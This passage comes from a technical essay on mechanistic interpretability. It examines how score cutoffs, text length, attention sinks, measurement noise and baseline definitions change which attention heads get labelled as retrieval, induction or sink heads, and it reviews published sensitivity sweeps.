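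The published ranks don't give the exact count at a cutoff, but they do give limits for it. If the 40th head scores 0.107 and the 50th scores 0.088, then between 40 and 49 heads pass a cutoff of 0.1. The same reasoning gives these ranges:

| Model | Above 0.5 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.08 | Above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1–9 | 20–29 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 80–89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1–9 | 20–29 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 90–99 |
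| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1–9 | 10–19 | 40–49 | 70–79 | 100 or more |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1–9 | 10–19 | 40–49 | 60–69 | 100 or more |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1–9 | 10–19 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 80–89 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 adds at most 28 heads in any of these models, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05, a change one-sixth as large, adds at least 31. The conventional cutoff is in a range where the heads' scores are closely spaced.

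The five models have similar numbers of retrieval heads at a cutoff of 0.1, with 40 to 49 each, but not at other cutoffs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has fewer retrieval heads than Llama-3-8B at a cutoff of 0.2 and more at 0.08. A researcher who used only the 0.1 cutoff would conclude that the two models have about the same number, but the counts are close there only because the models' curves cross near that cutoff.

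Gema and colleagues say that heads scoring below 0.1 may not retrieve reliably, but they switched off up to 100 heads in their experiments to avoid missing any that do. That choice makes sense because the 50th head's score does not set it apart from the 49th or the 51st.

The preprint *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by looking at which heads do the copying at each step of an answer, instead of averaging over many tests. It finds that these heads come from a long tail that a list slightly longer than the usual top 20 wouldn't capture. A head with a low average may still be important for particular tokens. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the weaker retrieval heads respond only to some parts of a needle, such as "eating a sandwich" but not the name of the park. It would be misleading to call such a head a non-retrieval head because it averages 0.08,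 or to call it a retrieval head without giving the score.

### A cutoff in an empty gap

Sometimes the cutoff hardly matters. In the preprint *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looks for heads that detect whether a token has already appeared in the text. Balogh tests them on sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". A head's selectivity is the attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position.

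Four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have selectivities of 146×, 74×, 53× and 51×, and the next highest is 2.7×. Balogh requires a selectivity above 3× and sets two other conditions, on how strongly and how reliably the head attends to the repeated word. Balogh notes that the exact cutoff doesn't matter because the gap is so wide. Any selectivity cutoff from 2.7× to just under 51× would pick out the same four heads.

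Even so, 3× is an odd place to put it. It is only slightly above the fifth head, which a modest measurement error could push over the line. The middle of the gap, in terms of ratios, is

√(2.7 × 51) ≈ 12

A cutoff of 12× would be more than four times the fifth head's selectivity and less than a quarter of the fourth head's. Putting the cutoff well inside a gap this wide has no downside.

Despite the gap, one of the four heads lost the label after a further control. Balogh took 200-token texts, varied how many different tokens they contained, and then presented tokens that hadn't appeared before. A head that checks for repetition should mostly ignore the earlier text when the token is new. L3H0, the head at 51×, always put more than a tenth of its attention on the earlier text, even when that text contained only five different tokens. Ordinary comparison heads did the same. Balogh therefore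 relabelled L3H0 as a head that attends to earlier text in general, which left three heads in the category.

No sensible cutoff would have removed L3H0's label but kept L1H11's, because the two heads have almost the same score and are both far from the other 140. L1H11 also wrongly responded to new tokens 63% of the time when the text contained five different tokens, 97% of the time with 20, and always with 50 or more, at which point the control can't distinguish it from L3H0.

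It's also unclear whether the gap exists in other models. Balogh applies the same rule to three more models and finds three such heads in GPT-2 medium, four in Pythia 160M and 27 in GPT-2 large. The preprint plots all the selectivities only for GPT-2 small, so the 27 heads in GPT-2 large could form another well-separated group, or many of them could be just above 3× and a cutoff of 4× might remove a good number.

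Balogh's other counts are even harder to interpret. The preprint reports 16 induction heads in GPT-2 small without giving the cutoff. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled six in the same model and found that the tenth-highest induction score was 0.367. If the two tests give similar scores, Balogh's cutoff must have been below 0.367. Without knowing the cutoff, we can learn little about the model from the difference between six and 16.

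A gap in the scores also helps only if the cutoff falls inside it. In one of the six training runs of TS-51M, Xu identified four first-layer heads that attend to the code word the model has to recall. Their selectivities for the code word are 42×, 43×, 76× and 95×, and the other 12 heads in the layer range from 2× to 18×. Any cutoff between 18× and 42× separates the two groups. But 50×, which Xu uses by default for induction circuits, would keep only two of the four, and 100× would keep none. Xu found these heads from the variety of their outputs and measured selectivity afterwards, so the default cutoff did not exclude any of them. Someone who applied it to a new model without looking at the scores could easily miss half the circuit.

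### Noise at the boundary

Each head's score is an average over a limited number of test sequences, so another set of sequences would give a slightly different score. Most heads would keep the same label, but the label of a head near the cutoff may depend on which sequences the researcher drew.

Suppose a head's true score, the average over infinitely many sequences, is s, and the measured score varies around it with standard error σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the head passes a cutoff t with probability

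P = Φ((s − t)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A head with a true score of 0.31 and a standard error of 0.02 is half a standard error above a cutoff of 0.30, so it passes about 69% of the time. If two laboratories measured it independently, they would give it the same label only about 57% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A few other values show how quickly the problem fades with distance:

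| True score | Chance of passing a cutoff of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | 2% |
| 0.28 | 16% |
| 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.31 | 69% |
| 0.32 | 84% |
| 0.34 | 98% |

Running more sequences narrows the uncertain zone slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many sequences. A head whose true score is exactly at the cutoff passes half the time, regardless of the number of sequences.

Balogh is unusual in giving an interval for each selectivity. The 95% interval is 42× to 61× for L3H0 and 47× to 59× for L1H11. Both are well above the 3× cutoff, so noise doesn't affect whether these heads count as matching at that cutoff. With a cutoff of 50×, both heads would pass on their measured values, but both intervals extend below the cutoff. The count is therefore four at 3×, but could be anywhere from two to four at 50×.

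For retrieval heads, a rough calculation shows what noise can do in a crowded region. A score that stays between 0 and 1 and averages 0.1 has a standard deviation of at most √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Over 600 independent tests, the standard error is then at most

0.3/√600 ≈ 0.012

In Llama-3-8B, the heads ranked 40 to 50 by Gema and colleagues score between 0.107 and 0.088, all within about one such standard error of the 0.1 cutoff. With scores this close together and errors this large, roughly seven heads would match in one of two independent runs but not the other. The total counts would typically differ by only two or three, because heads that drop out are partly replaced by heads that come in. Similar counts therefore don't show that the same heads matched in both runs.

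The true standard error could be well below this upper limit, and Wu and colleagues report that the average score settles after a few samples. But their 600 tests use only three needles, so they aren't independent. A new set of needles could shift the scores by more than the calculation allows.

Labels can also be unstable far from any cutoff. If a rule labels each head by its strongest pattern, a head is near the boundary between two labels when those two patterns are about equally strong. Xu labelled 30 heads of GPT-2 124M by where they attend from the last position in the text, then repeated the test at four earlier positions. Of the 23 heads labelled as attending to the current or the previous token, 18 kept their label at every position. Most of the changes were between those two types.

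## Why does the same cutoff mean different things across inputs and models?

A head's score changes from one test to the next even though its parameters don't. The score averages attention weights, which depend on how long the text is, which tokens it contains, whether it opens with a special start token, and how much attention the first position receives. If any of these changes, a cutoff of 0.3 or 50× sets a different standard.

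### Longer texts

Attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of attention whatever their content, are the best-documented case. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, wanted to compare how common sinks are across many models, which is impractical by looking at heatmaps. For a text of T tokens, they average the attention a head pays to the first one:

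α = (1/T) Σ a(i, 1), summed over i = 1 … T

A head counts as a sink head if α exceeds a cutoff ε, and a model's score is the share of its heads that pass:

Sink(ε) = (number of heads with α > ε) / (total number of heads)

This is the count curve for first-token attention, divided by the number of heads. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and α is at least 1/T. In a three-token text, every head passes a cutoff of 0.3.

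Averaging over 100 sequences, Gu and colleagues found that the measured share of sink heads tends to fall as the text gets longer, and that it falls more at stricter cutoffs. A simple model shows how this can happen with no change in the heads. Suppose a head always gives the first token 50 times the weight it gives any other token. At position i, the first token then gets 50/(50 + i − 1) of the attention, which shrinks as more tokens compete for it:

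| Length of text | α | Passes 0.3? | Passes 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| 256 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| 512 | 0.24 | No | No |
| 1,024 | 0.15 | No | No |

The stricter cutoff excludes this head first. A fixed cutoff is also further above chance in longer texts. A head that attended uniformly would have an α of about 0.074 at 64 tokens and 0.0073 at 1,024, so a cutoff of 0.3 is about four times the uniform value in the short text and about 41 times in the long one.

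Gu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to find an optimal cutoff and that they use the measure only as an empirical gauge. They wanted a cutoff that was strict but not very sensitive to length. Stricter cutoffs are more sensitive to length, so they chose 0.3 as a compromise, based on their chart of share against length. To make comparisons fair, they also fix the length at 64 tokens, though they don't say why they chose 64. The small models they train themselves have a context length of 2,048 tokens, so the measure covers about the first 3% of that context.

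### The same heads on different inputs

Holding the length and the cutoff fixed isn't enough. Gu and colleagues ran four models on natural text, on random tokens, and on a single random token repeated over and over. The table gives the percentage of heads that count as sink heads:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
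| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Mistral-7B has a larger share of sink heads than LLaMA2-7B on natural text and a smaller share on random tokens. GPT2-XL has the lowest share in the first two columns and the highest in the third.

The zeros occur because Mistral and the LLaMA models use position only when they compare two tokens. If every token is the same, the residual stream is also the same at every position, so nothing distinguishes the first position, and the attention that would have gone there spreads across the text. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position before the first layer, so its first position is still distinct.

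Gu and colleagues found that the share of sink heads barely changed across 17 kinds of text from the Pile. But induction scores usually come from random tokens, and switching Mistral-7B from natural text to random tokens removes more than a fifth of its sink heads.

### What the first token takes from other patterns

Each row of attention weights sums to one, so attention on the first token leaves less for the induction target. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token, 0.16 to the induction target and 0.04 to everything else. It fails an induction cutoff of 0.3, and would fail even if the remaining 0.04 also went to the target. Yet 80% of the attention it doesn't give to the first token goes to the induction target.

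The 0.16 may also matter more than its size suggests. A head copies a value vector from each position, which it computes from the residual stream there. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. They conclude that the sink stores surplus attention without contributing much to the output. If so, most of what the invented head writes could come from the induction target, even though the target receives little of its attention.

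Models differ in how much attention their sinks absorb, sometimes because of training choices that have no obvious connection to induction. Gu and colleagues trained small models that differed only in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 18% to 41%, while prediction error on held-out text rose only from 3.73 to 3.80. They didn't measure induction scores, but two models of nearly equal quality could have different amounts of attention left for other tokens.

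A start token also matters because the sink usually forms on whatever comes first. Without a start token, that is the first token of the test sequence. In a random sequence written twice, this token is a duplicate-token target but never an induction target, because induction targets begin at position 2. A head that attends only to the first token would score 0 for induction and 1/N for duplicate-token attention, where N is the length of the sequence before it is repeated. That score is a negligible 0.02 when N is 50 but 0.2 when N is five. Olsson and colleagues noted that omitting the start token can also lower induction scores.

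In some models the weights don't sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced the usual normalised attention with a version that computes each weight separately, and no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no attention weights in the ordinary sense. In the preprint *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe how one token affects another using a matrix of coefficients that can be negative. They still find that influence concentrates on the first token in the later layers of Falcon-Mamba-7B. To apply a cutoff of 0.3 to such a model, someone would first have to define what it is a fraction of.

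### How much attention is 50×?

Selectivity is supposed to help with differences in length. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* prints this formula for it:

selectivity = (attention to the target) / (1/(T − k))

where k is the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, the baseline is 1/255. A selectivity of 50× then means that the head gives the target 50/255, or about 0.20, of its attention, and 100× means about 0.39. A head that gave the target all its attention would reach 255×, and no head could go higher.

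The reported values are far higher. The strongest induction head in GPT-2 124M has a selectivity of 681×, and the strongest previous-token head in Pythia 1B has a selectivity of 98 million. The baseline used to calculate these figures can't be 1/(T − k).

The baseline is probably the average attention that the head gives to each of the other positions. This is an inference from the published numbers, and it contradicts the printed formula. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists a baseline for each head of the small model TS-51M, and these baselines differ between heads that saw the same texts. A baseline of 1/(T − k) would be the same for all of those heads. A companion preprint, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), also supports the inference, since it describes selectivity as relative to a "uniform-other baseline".

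The ratios support the same conclusion. One TS-51M head gives 0.228 of its attention to the code word and has a selectivity of 76×. Another gives 0.268 and has a selectivity of 95×. By the printed formula, selectivity divided by attention equals T − k, so it should be the same for both heads, but it is 333 for the first and 354 for the second. If the baseline is instead the leftover attention divided evenly among n other positions, n is 257 for the first head and 259 for the second, which agree to within rounding. According to a note on numerical precision, Xu switched to 32-bit numbers for early training stages of Pythia 1B because the baseline attention was too small for 16-bit numbers to represent. This is a further hint, because 16-bit numbers can represent a baseline of 1/255.

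If the inference is right, a selectivity of s with 256 tokens and one target corresponds to an attention weight of

a = s/(s + 255)

The two readings compare as follows:

| Selectivity | Attention by the printed formula | Attention if the baseline is the leftover average |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30× | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50× | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 100× | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 203× | 0.80 | 0.44 |
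| 681× | Impossible | 0.73 |
| 27,776× | Impossible | 0.99 |

The difference is small at the low cutoffs but large for the strongest induction head in Pythia 410M, at 203×. That head gives its target either most of its attention or less than half.

The second reading also explains the very large previous-token values. As a head's attention to its target approaches 1, the leftover attention approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. The two strongest previous-token heads in Pythia 1B have selectivities of 98 million and 1.1 million, and they give their targets about 0.999997 and 0.9998 of their attention. The first head's selectivity is about 90 times the second's, but their attention to the target differs by roughly 0.0002.

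A multiple doesn't remove the dependence on length either. With the leftover average as the baseline, the same cutoff translates differently at each length:

| Length of text | Attention needed for 50× | Selectivity at an attention of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.44 | 27× |
| 256 | 0.16 | 109× |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 438× |

A head that gives its target 0.3 of its attention fails a cutoff of 50 times uniform attention at 64 tokens but passes it at 256. Which kind of cutoff is more stable depends on how a head's attention changes as texts get longer. A fixed score treats a head the same way at every length if the head always gives its target the same share of attention, while a multiple does so if the head always favors its target by the same factor, as in the sink example.

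The first token can also distort a multiple, depending on whether it counts among the "other" positions. For the head that gives 0.80 to the first token, 0.16 to the induction target and 0.04 to the rest, including the first token in the baseline makes the average over the 255 other positions about 0.0033 and the selectivity 49×. Excluding it makes the average over the remaining 254 positions about 0.00016 and the selectivity 1,016×. With the same attention weights, the head either narrowly misses a 50× cutoff or exceeds it by a factor of about 20. Neither Xu's definition nor the published ratios show whether the baseline includes the first token.

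Multiples for different patterns can also have different denominators. The companion preprint tests for name movers by dividing a head's attention to the correct name by its attention to the wrong one. The strongest name mover in Pythia 1B attends to the correct name 19.9 times as much as to the wrong one, yet a multiple of 19.9× would fail every default cutoff for labels in the first paper. For heads that attend to the wrong name, Xu requires a ratio of at least 2 and also at least 0.1 of the head's attention. The second condition is sensible because the ratio can be large even when the head barely attends to either name.

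### Text tokens and speech tokens

SpiritLM is a convenient model for testing how the vocabulary affects scores, because it has both text and speech tokens. It is Llama-2-7B trained further on mixed sequences of text and speech, with each speech token representing 25 milliseconds of audio. The preprint *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* scored SpiritLM's heads on repeated random sequences of text tokens only, speech tokens only, or 25 text and 25 speech tokens in random order. It averaged the scores over 25 sequences of each type and left out the most common and rarest 4% of the vocabulary.

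Roughly the same heads stood out on all three inputs, but their scores were higher on some than on others. A fixed cutoff would therefore find different numbers of induction heads in the same model depending on whether the test used text or speech. The original model, Llama-2-7B, generally scored higher than SpiritLM. This comparison is fairest on text tokens, since Llama-2-7B never learned the speech tokens. The preprint suggests that training on speech may have weakened induction, but says this needs checking.

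Ranking the heads only partly solves this problem. The preprint also scored heads on realistic prompts, in which the model sees sentences in text and speech and then has to read a new one aloud. It took the 50 highest-scoring heads for text tokens and the 50 highest for speech tokens. The two lists share 25 heads, a Jaccard overlap of 25/75, or one third, whereas two random lists of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share only two or three. But a researcher who tested only text would miss the other 25 heads on the speech list, and switching off those 25 hurt the read-aloud task about as much as switching off all 50 on the list.

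Scores on realistic prompts also depend on how often tokens recur, which random sequences hold constant. In the preprint, a head's score is its total attention to its induction targets divided by the number of text or speech tokens, apparently including tokens that haven't occurred before and so have no target. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the target whenever there is one. It scores 0.72 on speech if nine in ten speech tokens are repeats, and 0.40 on text if half the text tokens are repeats. Repeats also make up a larger share of the tokens in slower speech than in faster speech. Dividing by the number of tokens that have a target would remove this effect.

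### Comparing two models

Counts from two models are comparable only if both use the same formula and target, the same length and number of copies, the same position or positions for measuring attention, and the same treatment of the start token. If the cutoff is a multiple of a baseline, the baseline must also match, including whether it includes the first token.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* meets most of these conditions for its natural-text models, which all take the same induction test, but the test's tokens may not be comparable across models. Xu draws token IDs from 100 up to 10,000, and the same ID can stand for different text in models with different tokenizers. The companion preprint avoids this problem on its own tasks by using only words that are a single token in all three of its models. Random tokens don't need a shared word list, so drawing them from the same frequency range in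 each vocabulary would be a reasonable substitute.

Attention sinks differ in strength between models, and no choice of test can equalise them. Under Xu's strongest-label rule, first-token heads make up 54% of heads in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B. OLMo 1B also has by far the smallest share of heads above the noise floor for induction, less than a fifth of the share in Pythia 1B or OLMoE. Xu links these shares to how dominant the first token is. The evidence is thin, because it covers only three models and OLMoE has more first-token heads than Pythia 1B without having a smaller share above the floor. Still, if the baseline includes the first token, strong sinks would lower induction selectivities, and OLMo 1B could have fewer matching heads at a given cutoff even if its heads were equally good at finding the target among the other tokens.

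One remedy is to leave out the first token and score each head on how it divides the rest of its attention. The hypothetical head with 0.16 on its target then scores 0.80. But a head that gives 0.99 to the first token and 0.008 to the target also scores 0.80, even though it hardly attends to the target. Requiring at least 0.1 of the total attention to be on the target, as Xu does for heads that attend to the wrong name, would keep the first head and drop the second, but it would add another cutoff.

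## What have published sweeps over cutoffs found?

Researchers who use a conventional cutoff often rerun part of their analysis with a few other values, called a sweep or sensitivity analysis, and report that their findings hold. The published sweeps mostly support the direction of the findings. They provide weaker evidence about the size of the effects and about which heads match, partly because few papers report those at each cutoff.

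### How to run a sweep

Before computing anything, the researcher writes down the statistic the claim rests on, the result that would contradict it, and the range of cutoffs to try. Someone who picks the range afterwards can stop just short of the value at which the finding fails. The range should include the cutoffs that other papers use and be wide enough for the number of matching heads to change severalfold. If only a few heads enter or leave the set, the statistic will probably stay the same whether or not the claim is sound.

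The researcher next scores every head once. For each cutoff, they then record the number of matching heads, their Jaccard overlap with the default set, and the statistic recomputed on the new set. A sweep can also help choose a cutoff, as in Xu's ablation experiment, but then the same sweep can't also be used to test the chosen value.

When only the cutoff moves, the overlap follows directly from the counts. It becomes informative when the score or the test text changes too, because two sets of the same size can then contain different heads. Some overlap will occur by chance. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, note that two random sets, each with k% of a model's heads, have an expected overlap of about

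J = k/(200 − k)

This is 0.015 for the top 3% and 0.053 for the top 10%, so longer lists overlap more even if they are unrelated.

The conclusion can change even when the count barely does. If one head accounts for most of an effect, moving the cutoff past that head changes the count by one but removes most of the effect. The count can also change a lot without reversing the conclusion. Suppose the 40 heads above a cutoff of 0.1 differ from the rest of the model by 0.6 on some measure, and another 40 heads between 0.05 and 0.1 don't differ from the rest at all. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05 doubles the count and roughly halves the difference, to 0.3, but doesn't change its sign.

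A paper could then report that its finding holds at both cutoffs even though none of the added heads has the property. Testing the added heads separately would reveal this, but none of the sweeps described below includes that test.

### A range too narrow to fail

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, look for heads that attend to one word of a related pair and raise the logit of the other. For example, if the text mentions a nice pen, such a head might attend to "pen" and make "nice" more likely. They score the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on how much each one raises the second word's logit compared with those of the other words so far. A case counts towards the score only if the first word gets the head's highest attention weight and that weight is more than 2.2 times the next highest.

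Ren and colleagues use a cutoff of 2.2 to filter the cases that go into the score. They chose 2.2 because fewer than 5% of the ratios were higher. They decide which heads get the label by picking out those that stand out in a heatmap of the scores, not by applying this cutoff.

They also try cutoffs of 2.0 and 2.5, and conclude from the heatmaps that a similar set of heads scores highly each time, but they report no counts or overlaps. If a head split all its attention between two tokens, ratios of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5 would correspond to giving the first token 67%, 69% and 71%, so a range this narrow was very unlikely to produce a different answer. The sweep covers only grammatical relations, such as subject and verb, and leaves out the paper's seven semantic relations, such as part and whole.

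Dropping the 2.2 requirement, which is equivalent to lowering the cutoff to 1, would be a much stronger test. Ren and colleagues do this when they follow heads through training, because too few heads meet the requirement early on. But they do it on a different model, which they trained themselves, so it doesn't show how much the requirement matters in InternLM2-1.8B.

### From the top 1% to the top 10%

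Yang, Cho and Inoue study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as eight sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". They separate task recognition (working out the possible labels) from task learning (working out which label is right). They score each head's output for both and take the top 3% on each score, about 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B.

Removing the top task-recognition heads cuts the share of answers that are valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top task-learning heads lowers accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that different heads handle task recognition and task learning.

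They then repeat the experiment with the top 1% to 10% of heads, in steps of one percentage point (about 10 to 102 heads). The pattern holds at every cutoff. It might not have, since removing a tenth of a model's heads might well have stopped it from producing valid labels, whichever heads were removed. With a top-k rule the researcher chooses the number of heads, so the sweep can only test whether the conclusion is stable. The paper presents the results as charts and describes the trend in words.

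The sweep also suggests that the task-recognition heads don't form a distinct group. Yang and colleagues add the heads' outputs to a model given no examples, and accuracy keeps improving until they include about the top 7%, more than twice their default of 3%. They take this as a reason to use a percentage instead of looking for a few exceptional heads, but it is equally a reason not to treat the top 3% as the complete set.

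*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* also varies k, using 20, 50 and 100. Going by Gema and colleagues' published retrieval scores for Llama-3-8B, raising k from 20 to 100 is like lowering the cutoff from above 0.2 to below 0.05.

### Sinks at four cutoffs

The preprint *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gives the values at every cutoff. In it, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues study why the first token becomes an attention sink. Unlike later tokens, the first token can attend only to itself, so they force the token at position 16 to do the same in every layer and check whether it becomes a sink too.

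They use a version of the measure from Gu and colleagues. Position 16 is a sink for a head if it receives more than a cutoff ε of the attention, averaged over position 16 and all later positions. The default is 0.3, and the texts have 64 tokens and no start token. The table gives the percentage of heads for which position 16 is a sink after the intervention:

| Model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
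| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 | 84.0 | 53.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.2 | 74.2 | 45.3 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.0 | 15.1 | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 75.3 | 50.9 | 21.7 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 69.8 | 47.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |

Without the intervention, the share is below 4% for every model at every cutoff. Kiya and colleagues write that the overall trends are consistent whatever the cutoff. The share does rise with the intervention in all 20 comparisons, but the size of the increase in Llama-2-7B ranges from more than 90 percentage points to less than one, depending on the cutoff.

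In Mistral-7B at a cutoff of 0.5, the increase is only 0.2 percentage points, or about two heads out of 1,024. The intervention could produce this increase without creating a sink. It sets position 16's attention to itself to 1, and this is one of the 49 weights in the average. That change alone can raise the average by as much as 1/49, or about 0.02, which is enough to lift a head that was just below the cutoff.

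The collapse at 0.5 happens because position 16 has to share attention with the first token, which is still a sink after the intervention. At 0.3, position 1 is a sink for 91.6% of heads in Llama-2-7B and position 16 for 84.0%, so both must be sinks for at least 75.6% of heads. At 0.5, position 16 would have to receive more attention than all other positions combined, and it almost never does. The heads seem to divide their attention between an old sink and a new one, which is a more specific finding than a consistent trend and is visible only when the cutoffs are compared.

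The effect of the cutoff also depends on the text. The figures above are for Wikipedia articles. On maths problems of the same length, position 16 is a sink for 88.8% of heads in Llama-2-7B with a cutoff of 0.2, close to the 92.5% for Wikipedia. With a cutoff of 0.4, it is a sink for 5.8% of heads on maths problems, compared with 53.1% on Wikipedia.

For Mistral-7B, the start token affects the count of sink heads more than the cutoff does. At a cutoff of 0.3, the first position is a sink for 98.3% of heads when the input has a start token and for 3.4% when it doesn't.

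In another experiment, Kiya and colleagues vary the length of the text as well as the cutoff, and here they do find a failure. They run the models on a single repeated token, which normally produces no sink. With 16 tokens and a cutoff of 0.2, however, between 75% and 96% of heads count as sink heads, depending on the model. At 0.3, fewer than 1% do. A head that attends uniformly to 16 tokens gives the first one an average of

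(1/16)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 0.21

so a cutoff of 0.2 labels heads that have no preference at all. A sweep over cutoffs at 64 tokens would have missed this, because uniform attention then scores about 0.07.

Claims that something has no effect need a sweep too. Kiya and colleagues also test whether sinks depend on rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating the vectors that determine attention weights. They give the first token the rotation of a later position and conclude that this doesn't substantially reduce sinks. In Qwen2-7B, the share of sink heads falls from 86.8% to 86.7% at a cutoff of 0.2, and from 61.1% to 52.9% at 0.5. It's debatable whether a fall of eight points is substantial, but the evidence for "no effect" is clearly weaker at the stricter cutoff.

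### Retrieval heads and RoPE

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, varies the cutoff and then replaces the score. The paper is an unreviewed, single-author preprint that nobody has independently replicated. Bayram hides a random five-character passphrase in a long text and asks the model for it. A head's score is the share of tests in which its highest attention weight, at the point where the answer begins, falls on the sentence with the passphrase. Heads that score above 0.1 count as retrieval heads.

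Model developers raise a RoPE setting called the base to help models handle longer texts. Bayram asks whether a higher base leaves a model with fewer retrieval heads. Bayram also asks whether retrieval heads have larger or smaller query weights than other heads, because an earlier paper had proposed the size of these weights as a sign of how useful a head's dimensions are. Bayram measures this with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

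| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads in three runs | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42, 36, 33 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47, 49, 50 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87, 81, 85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59, 58, 63 | −0.49 |

Only the results for OLMo and Qwen are statistically significant once Bayram allows for similarities between heads in the same layer. Since these two results have opposite signs, Bayram concludes that no single rule relates query weights to retrieval.

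The sweep runs from 0.05 to 0.3, which is wide enough to be a real test because it covers the region where retrieval scores are usually most crowded. Qwen's d stays between −0.56 and −0.47, and OLMo's stays between 0.22 and 0.55. Both remain significant, while Llama-3.1 shows no effect at any cutoff. These results support the claim that Qwen and OLMo have effects of opposite sign, but not a precise figure for OLMo, whose largest value is two and a half times its smallest. Bayram gives no range for Llama-2, whose d of 0.47 is nearly as large as OLMo's but isn't significant.

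The sweep also omits the number of heads at each cutoff, which is needed to answer the first question. Bayram argues that a higher base doesn't reduce the number of retrieval heads, citing 47 in Llama-3.1 and 42 in Llama-2. A gap of five heads at one cutoff is weak evidence, even though Llama-3.1 had more in all three runs, because the order could reverse at another cutoff. Bayram later writes that the number rises with the base across the four models, but Qwen has the highest base and fewer retrieval heads than OLMo.

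The counts also vary when the cutoff is fixed. At a cutoff of 0.1, Bayram counts between 81 and 95 matching heads in the finished OLMo model, depending on the experiment. Storing the model's weights at a different numerical precision changes the count from 87 to 90, and the two sets of heads have an overlap of 0.95. The count climbs from about 100 to between 300 and 449 when Bayram applies the same procedure to earlier versions of OLMo, saved during training. The preprint doesn't explain why the finished model has so many fewer.

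### Replacing the score

Bayram's first score is simplified, so Bayram checks it against a stricter copying score. To compute the stricter score, Bayram feeds the model the correct answer and measures how much attention each head pays to the passphrase while the model processes the answer's tokens. When Bayram takes the same number of top heads from each ranking, the two lists have a Jaccard overlap of 0.22 for Qwen and 0.47 for OLMo.

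The preprint describes this as sharing 22% and 47% of the heads, but the Jaccard overlap divides by all the heads on either list. When two lists have the same length, the fraction of each list that also appears on the other is

2J/(1 + J)

which gives 36% for Qwen and 64% for OLMo. Both overlaps are well above chance. If the lists are about as long as in Bayram's main experiment, random lists would have an overlap of about 0.04. Still, most of the heads on Qwen's first list lose the label when the score changes. The cutoff plays no part in this because the lists are equally long.

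With the copying score, the main effect keeps its sign, and d goes from 0.28 to 0.45 for OLMo and from −0.58 to −0.62 for Qwen. Bayram argues that the small overlap between the lists strengthens the result, since different heads lead to the same conclusion. That would be more convincing if the lists had no heads in common, but more than a third of Qwen's heads are on both, and they could account for the effect in each case. Computing d separately for the heads that appear on only one list would show whether they do.

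For Mistral-7B, changing the score changes a conclusion. RoPE rotates some dimensions of a head's vectors quickly and others slowly, and the slow ones help distinguish positions that are far apart. Bayram sets the slowest eighth of the dimensions to zero in the top half of the retrieval heads and measures how often the model still recalls the passphrase. As a control, Bayram does the same to other heads in the same layers.

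With heads from the first score, this lowers Mistral's recall by only about 0.2 compared with zeroing the fastest dimensions. The control lowers recall further, to 0.585 in one run and zero in another. The heads labelled as retrieval heads therefore appear to matter less than unlabelled ones. With heads from the copying score, recall collapses completely, while the control leaves it at 1.00. The two lists overlap by 0.36, so nearly half the heads on the copying list are missing from the first list. The first control group may therefore have included real retrieval heads. Bayram gives much the same explanation, but the copying-score result comes from a single run.

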